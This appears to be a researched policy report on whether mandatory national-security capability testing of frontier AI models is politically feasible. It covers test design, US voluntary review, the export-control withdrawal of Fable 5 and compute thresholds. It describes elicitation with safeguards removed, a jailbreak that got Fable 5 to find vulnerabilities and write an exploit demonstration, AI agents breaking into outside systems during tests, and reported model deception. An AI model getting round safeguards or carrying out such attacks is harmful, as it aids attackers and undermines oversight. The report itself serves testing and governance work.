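# Political feasibility of mandatory AI capability testing for national security threats

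## What the tests look for and who requires them today

A national security capability test is a structured assessment of whether an AI model can seriously help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Governments want such tests mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they want them before release because release is hard to undo. Although a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters have been published, can go on running or altering it.

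The tests measure what a model could do for a determined user, which can differ from how it behaves in ordinary use. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have the knowledge, and someone may find a prompt that extracts it, or steal the model's parameters and remove its safeguards.

Lawmakers have settled on roughly the same list of threats. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that every US state bill it examines covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. The bills set a high threshold for catastrophe, above 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Federal policy is narrower. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 to set up a voluntary review, defines a "covered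 frontier model" by its cyber abilities alone, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but superb at virology would fall outside the definition. This focus is probably due in large part to Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April 2026 after it reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

### How a test works

A cyber test starts with a threat scenario, such as a moderately skilled criminal group trying to get from one employee's laptop to the servers that run a hospital. The testers build a practice network with realistic flaws and isolate it from the internet so that the AI can't reach real systems. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that by early August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during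 tests.

Testers also need a version of the model that refuses less, because the version customers get refuses many requests and a test on it would largely measure refusals. Developers frequently give US government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The next step, elicitation, means drawing out what the model can do, and it takes the most skill. Security specialists connect the model to the tools a hacker would use, let it run commands and read the results, rewrite instructions that didn't work, and give it many attempts. If they make only a weak effort, the model will seem safer than it is, and a competent criminal will be able to get more out of it than the test did.

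When the model reaches the hospital's servers, the testers compare that result with how far professionals get on the same network in a day, and how far a beginner gets with a search engine and ordinary hacking software. The model adds little if freely available tools already do the job, but a lot if the beginner never gets past the laptop. Because a score alone means very little, they finish with a written judgement that covers which stages of the attack the model completed, with what budget and how many tries, how that compares with people working without it, and how confident the testers are.

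A biological test has to use substitutes for the real task, because nobody can responsibly let a model help a volunteer make a pathogen. The scenario might involve a person with some laboratory training and no state backing who wants to obtain and grow a dangerous organism. Specialists break that project into stages, identify the ones where people usually fail, and write questions or harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills. They again test a version of the model with weakened safeguards, and they question it as a patient user would, following up on vague answers and asking it to diagnose a failed experiment.

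For the comparison, testers can randomly split volunteers with similar training into two groups, one with the internet and the other with both the internet and the model. The difference in their success rates measures uplift, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers complete the task with the internet alone and 18 of 50 complete it with the model too. Success rises from 20% to 36%, an uplift of 16 percentage points. But with groups that small, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 33 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no help to a great deal. The written judgement has to account for that uncertainty and for the difference between a harmless stand-in task and a real weapon, and there is no formula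 for how many points of uplift count as serious help.

Randomised trials with volunteers are slow, so testers often use question sets instead. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and published in October 2026, has 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale's research lead was more surprised that models still answered in most cases when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests. The accuracy figures alone do not measure uplift, which would also require knowing how well a novice does without the model.

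Nuclear and radiological tests resemble biological ones, but much of what a grader needs to know is classified, so people with security clearances have to write and mark the questions. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings.

### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily committed to do so at the White House in July 2023 (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023). Their commitments include internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points, for risks including biological and cyber threats (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

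The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's model-testing body and sits within NIST, the federal standards institute. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Many people still call it CAISI. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

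The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its August deadline for finishing the voluntary framework around that benchmark, but has declined to disclose what is in it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for the government. In summer 2026, it warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models.

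Third-party auditors are private organisations, independent of the developer, that test models or check the developer's own tests. In September 2026 six companies signed a joint commitment on audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any way to enforce it. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

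### Four duties that people confuse

"Mandatory testing" can refer to at least four different obligations, and a politician who supports one of them may be firmly against the next.

The lightest requirement is to publish a safety plan. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, with redactions if needed. Developers choose the tests. They don't have to use an outside evaluator, but they must disclose whether they do.

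Under a duty to report results, the developer still runs the tests, but the government sees the results. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed this kind of duty by requiring AI companies to carry out safety tests and share the results. Incident reporting is different because it applies only after something has gone wrong, which is when the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline, for example, starts to run.

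When the law requires outside testing, someone other than the developer chooses the questions or at least checks the answers. Legislators in New York and California included a third-party requirement in drafts of their bills but later removed it. Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved in its analysis to June 2026. In Congress, a draft called the SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Unless the law also attaches consequences to the results, a company can still release a model after outside testers find something alarming.

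A duty to obtain approval closes that gap, because the developer may not release the model until a regulator agrees. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create this sort of licensing system. The SAFE AI Act is similar, but it would instead let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If an overworked regulator does nothing, a model that needs approval stays unreleased, while one that the government merely has the power to block can be released if it meets the required standards.

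Executive Order 14409 imposes none of the four. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers developers a way to give the government access for up to 30 days before a covered model goes to other trusted partners, and specifies that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. Ten days after signing it, the administration used an export-control directive to bar people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Critics have this sort of episode in mind when they speak of de facto licensing, a system that is voluntary on paper but that companies feel unable to refuse.

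### What would make a duty feasible

For mandatory testing to be politically feasible, a legislature or an executive has to adopt a testing requirement, and that requirement has to survive lawsuits and changes of government. Companies also have to give capable testers the actual model, with enough time to examine it properly.

Problems have already arisen with adoption, survival and compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024 after strong opposition from industry. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Compliance is harder to see from outside. A company can keep its pledge to hire an auditor by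 the end of December and still take a long time to complete the audit, because the pledges set no date for finishing it.

These aims can also conflict. Dropping the outside evaluator from S.B. 53 may well have helped the bill become law, but it also reduced what the bill requires of companies.

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to put their models through national security capability tests. In July, the Congressional Research Service still treated a federal testing requirement as something Congress might consider. A House committee had by then advanced a bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By December, three stronger bills were pending.

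| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including red-teaming for biological and cyber risks | Akin Gump; White House |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a duty to test and share results | Congressional Research Service; 高 |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | CSIS |
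| June 2024 | The European Union enacts its AI Act | CSIS |
| August 2024 | The US testing body announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | MeriTalk |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's S.B. 1047 | CSIS |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's S.B. 53 | CSIS |
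| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act | CSIS |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos | CSIS |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | The government bars non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable through an export-control directive | CSIS |
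| 25 June 2026 | The House Science Committee advances a bill to put CAISI into law | Roll Call |
| 3 August 2026 | The White House confirms that its voluntary framework is complete and withholds the contents | Constantin; 高 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign a joint commitment on audits and internal controls | Duball |
| 28 October 2026 | Scale AI publishes DualChem, its first test built with the federal testing centre | FedScoop |
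| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes the companies' deadlines, including 31 December for hiring auditors | Stan |
| 4 December 2026 | Three frontier AI bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and the draft SAFE AI Act, await action in Congress | Hashim and colleagues |

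## Choosing between voluntary review and a legal duty

A legal duty to submit to national security tests adds little except paperwork and resentment if developers will submit anyway. Several of the leading American companies have let government testers examine their models since 2024, and in 2026 the Trump administration tried to turn these arrangements into a regular system of voluntary review. To substitute for a legal duty, the system would have to cover every developer whose model might be dangerous, give testers enough time before release, and lead to some action when the results are bad. The voluntary system's first real trial came early, in June 2026, when the government forced one company's newest models off the market and asked another company to hold back a launch.

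### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

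The testing body presented this work as building on President Biden's executive order, but the voluntary agreements survived the change of party in the White House that ended the order and its testing duty. CAISI renegotiated them to fit the new commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST.

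Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the labs saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid more draconian steps. If that's right, the voluntary system works partly because a compulsory one is possible, and developers might cooperate less if Congress promised never to legislate.

The agreements also have gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. Meta was still not among the companies that NIST named in May 2026. CAISI's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is good evidence that developers hand over models, including some they have never released. But NIST gave the figure without saying what the testers found or whether any company changed or delayed a model as a result.

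### The order Trump would not sign

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, the White House prepared an executive order that would have created a formal procedure for voluntary review. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then canceled it about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto czar, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry among some in the industry that a voluntary system could become de facto licensing, slow American developers and hand China the lead.

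The draft order that Trump turned down made the review voluntary, although some reports suggested otherwise. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full. It told agencies to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days, and it contained the same sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement as the final order. Tech Policy Press also noted that Trump had called the order a "blocker" although companies would not have had to submit anything. In contrast, The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described a mandatory 90-day review and a formal government power to evaluate models, and ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relayed earlier reports that the administration might be "demanding" access.

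Trump balked at a voluntary testing scheme, at least in part because people around him expected it to become compulsory. A voluntary scheme is therefore not the natural compromise it would have been if he had rejected compulsory testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both work at law schools, concluded that voluntary testing was the most this administration would accept and was not a foundation for anything stronger.

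Twelve days later, Trump privately signed an almost identical order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The review window shrank from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the agencies must now also consult the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the tech industry had won a minor victory, and that Sacks had delayed the order but barely changed it.

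Jones Walker, a law firm, takes the cut in the review window from 90 days to 30 as a sign that the review wasn't doing important safety work. In its view, the cut would otherwise have been a serious concession, and the administration made it because critics saw the review as a burden on competitiveness. That may be too cynical, because workload is also a reason to shorten the window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If each developer had used a full 90-day window, the government would have had about six models under review at any one time, compared with about two under 30-day windows. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether CAISI had the resources for the longer queue. Thirty days would be short for a biological trial with volunteers, but the order covers only cyber abilities.

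### What the signed order offers

The order published in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to build the classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework around it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. This access is subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

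The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but public release can come later, and the order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

The order's licensing clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials can still use any powers they have under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves those powers. Companies also couldn't enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

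The order also has no provision for a bad result. Suppose on day 20 of a review the testers find a model can break into a hospital's network without human help. The developer could still release it on schedule. Jones Walker describes what is missing as "the ability to say no". The Congressional Research Service adds that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem.

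### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the voluntary framework existed. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was released only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to defend computer systems.

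According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the letter contained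 no specific details of the national security concern.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then checked whether weaker models could do the same. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, at least eight in total, produced the same exploit demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the weaker models could check it.

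The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair account of their view, the government's own testers don't seem to have shared the alarm that led to the directive.

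The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its announcement, Anthropic offered government testers expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Commerce kept the power to pull back access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

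This gives some support to voluntary review, because Anthropic and the government fixed a specific problem and tested the fix in under three weeks once they were working on it together. But that work began only after a compulsory order. Anthropic had also taken part in pre-release testing with the government, and its model was still withdrawn three days after launch. Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify withdrawing a model.

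A law that only required a capability test wouldn't have helped much here. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a test of what that model can do would give nearly the same result for both. The dispute was about how easily someone could get past the safeguards and how much it mattered if they did. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same things.

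### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch.

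OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it didn't believe this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else. The company said it was going along with the process because it was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

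OpenAI judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" cyber level in the company's own safety framework. The flagship version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI also admitted that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools, which is a fair argument for having outsiders test it too.

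CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would launch the models publicly two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from an unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

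Taken on its own, this case shows voluntary review working about as well as anyone could hope. Officials had a concern, the company held back, government testers got more time with the model and its developers, and the public waited 13 days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI could have refused.

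### The charge of de facto licensing

In July the government's role seemed to grow again. CNBC reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials were now dictating which organisations could get early access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the companies had previously made that choice themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central government body and require companies to get Washington's sign-off before bringing partners into a launch. The White House said participation was voluntary. These reports rest on one or two anonymous sources, so the details may be wrong. If they are broadly right, officials had gone beyond the executive order, which has the government and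 the developer choose partners together.

The framework that the White House completed in August but decided not to publish didn't settle how much choice companies have. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its terms from press reports and an unnamed source. Developers are supposed to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and a mix of administration officials runs the review. The model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where employees have limited access to it. That could make participation fairly expensive, since a company might lose some use of its best model for a month and have to delay selling it.

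When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in his administration, argued that it really created an involuntary licensing system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he wrote that events had proved him correct. One major problem, in his view, was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get its licence.

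In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that together the steps do. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks later, the press reported a "green light", and the White House finished its rulebook in private. Conner regards the controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. He also worries that officials could secretly favour one party by giving its national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's committee. When Conner returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare, it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether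 companies may share models with other governments.

These critics come from different political camps, but they agree that companies have lost a real choice without gaining the protections that formal rules would give them. The Center for American Progress is left-leaning, while Adam Thierer is at the free-market R Street Institute. Thierer told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

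The White House has a good legal argument that its review is not a licensing system. Licensing makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and nothing in the executive order would have made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The critics are more convincing about incentives. OpenAI faced the request within two weeks of seeing officials take away a rival's product overnight, on evidence the rival considered trivial, so it did not need to be told what might happen if it refused. OpenAI said it agreed because a short delay was the best path to broad availability. That fits both accounts, since it might have feared that a launch without the delay would not last. If a company refused a request, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that review is voluntary in practice, but neither Anthropic's case nor OpenAI's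 was like that.

A company in this position can be worse off than an applicant for a formal licence, who would normally have a published standard to meet and a way to appeal. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without the draft order, officials would get access through back channels on terms they set case by case, an alternative Ball has called "opaque and essentially lawless". Trump did sign an order, but June still went much as the two had predicted, probably because the agencies had until August to write the rules. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written from outside the United States, called the approach volatile.

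### The Joint Commitment and the autumn releases

In September the administration tried a different kind of promise, the six-company agreement on audits and internal controls formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reported it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the agreement a positive step in many ways but said it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

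The commitment differs from the CAISI agreements in who tests the models and which companies take part. Government staff do the testing under the CAISI agreements, while each company hires its own auditor under the commitment. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the commitment, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but don't appear in either of NIST's announcements. A developer can therefore take part in only one of the two voluntary systems, and nobody is responsible for making them match.

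The commitment had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the deal as a "nonbinding accord". According to Stan, the companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

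This means the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The "key areas" that the new controls must monitor also still lack a full definition, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Unless that definition includes cyberattacks and weapons, a company could pass its audit without anyone learning much about the threats that prompted the controls.

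Developers kept releasing models in the meantime. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That launch did not repeat June's sudden withdrawal, which is mildly encouraging. But the executive order doesn't require anyone to disclose whether the government reviewed a model, how long the review took or what it found, and by November the testing centre had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model was reviewed at all, or whether a review found nothing or led to private changes.

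### What a law could add

Voluntary review has given government testers early access to models from major developers and, in the GPT-5.6 case, extra time when they asked for it, all without a vote in Congress or a lawsuit. A new statute might take years to give them as much.

Voluntary review can't guarantee that the next developer will agree to testing. A well-funded newcomer that has signed no agreement with CAISI could train a model as good at hacking as Mythos and ignore the framework. Officials who find out in time can ask for access, but if the company refuses, they have to choose between allowing the release and imposing something like the export controls that took Fable away from all its users. A fine for refusing a test would give them a milder option.

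Voluntary review also puts the companies that join at a disadvantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a lab that takes part ships later than one that doesn't. If two rivals are only weeks apart, the one that takes part could lose its lead during a month's review. A legal duty would impose the same delay on every American developer above the threshold. It wouldn't necessarily delay developers in China, so Sacks's objection would still apply.

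Congress could deal with the newcomer without creating a licence. It could require developers to tell the government about models above some threshold and provide access for 30 days, penalise those that refuse, and leave the release decision to the company. But the developer whose model broke into the hospital on day 20 could still release it. To prevent that, the government would need the legal power to delay or forbid a release.

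Some people who object to how the administration used its power in June still want the government to be able to restrict models. In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Such a law would constrain officials as well as developers.

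A legal duty to test would still need a standard for deciding when a result is bad enough to act on. Even if the tests had been compulsory in June, the Commerce Department would still have had to decide whether a jailbreak that at least eight other models could match was a good reason to withdraw Fable.

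## Deciding which models must be tested

A testing mandate must specify which models it covers. It should include every model that could seriously help an attacker and exclude the thousands that couldn't. Ideally, developers would also know whether a model would be covered before paying to train it. Legislators and agencies have tried four ways of deciding which models to cover: by the computing power used in training, by the developer's revenue or spending, by a measured ability, and by an official's decision about a particular model.

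### Training compute

The most common threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, engineers estimate the compute used in the first stage of training as six times the number of parameters in use at once, times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads. With 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, adds to the total.

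The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026 and only three above the higher one: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The three did not include Mythos, the model that started the argument in Washington.

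Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it from its training plan. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell early on if they are covered, whether the definitions are simple, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that required testing only above 10^26 operations would therefore miss most of these models. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders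 are poor at verifying compute.

Counting later training doesn't solve this. The California Legislature's *SB 53* and the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The EU also uses a cumulative total, which includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. But Anthropic's figure already includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

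"Most" does leave room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Mythos and Fable might have used more than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with roughly 10^26. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, a model well above the threshold could be matched less than a year later by one right at it.

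Governor Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Kaplan's disclosure makes that objection look much stronger.

A company can also stay under the threshold on purpose, by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations or by distillation, training a small model on a large one's answers. The American definitions don't mention the compute that went into the large model. New York's legislators once had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but dropped it.

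The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the responsible Commerce Department official must consider algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold but may only raise it. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so this may have changed. In California, an early version of S.B. 53 let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report recommending changes, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation approves of the law's limited reach but warns that its value depends partly on whether the state keeps the definition of "frontier" current.

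Kaplan was writing about a different measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits based partly on it. Loss would reflect efficiency gains that compute does not. However, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of their skill at writing code, so a threshold based on loss alone could miss a model that is very good at hacking.

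### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easier to check because companies keep audited accounts. According to the National Law Review, S.B. 53 reserves its most demanding duties for developers above the compute threshold whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding these duties by moving its model into a subsidiary with no revenue.

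The House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, largely kept the states' definition of a large developer, including its $500 million threshold. The draft also added a $50 million floor, below which a developer would have no frontier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Such a floor gives start-ups and their investors less reason to fight a bill, but it also exempts any laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue, however good its model is.

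The July text of the FRONTIER Act classifies developers by both their revenue and their AI development spending over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only very large developers must submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. Because a developer has to meet both thresholds, one that had spent $12 billion but had no revenue would not count as large.

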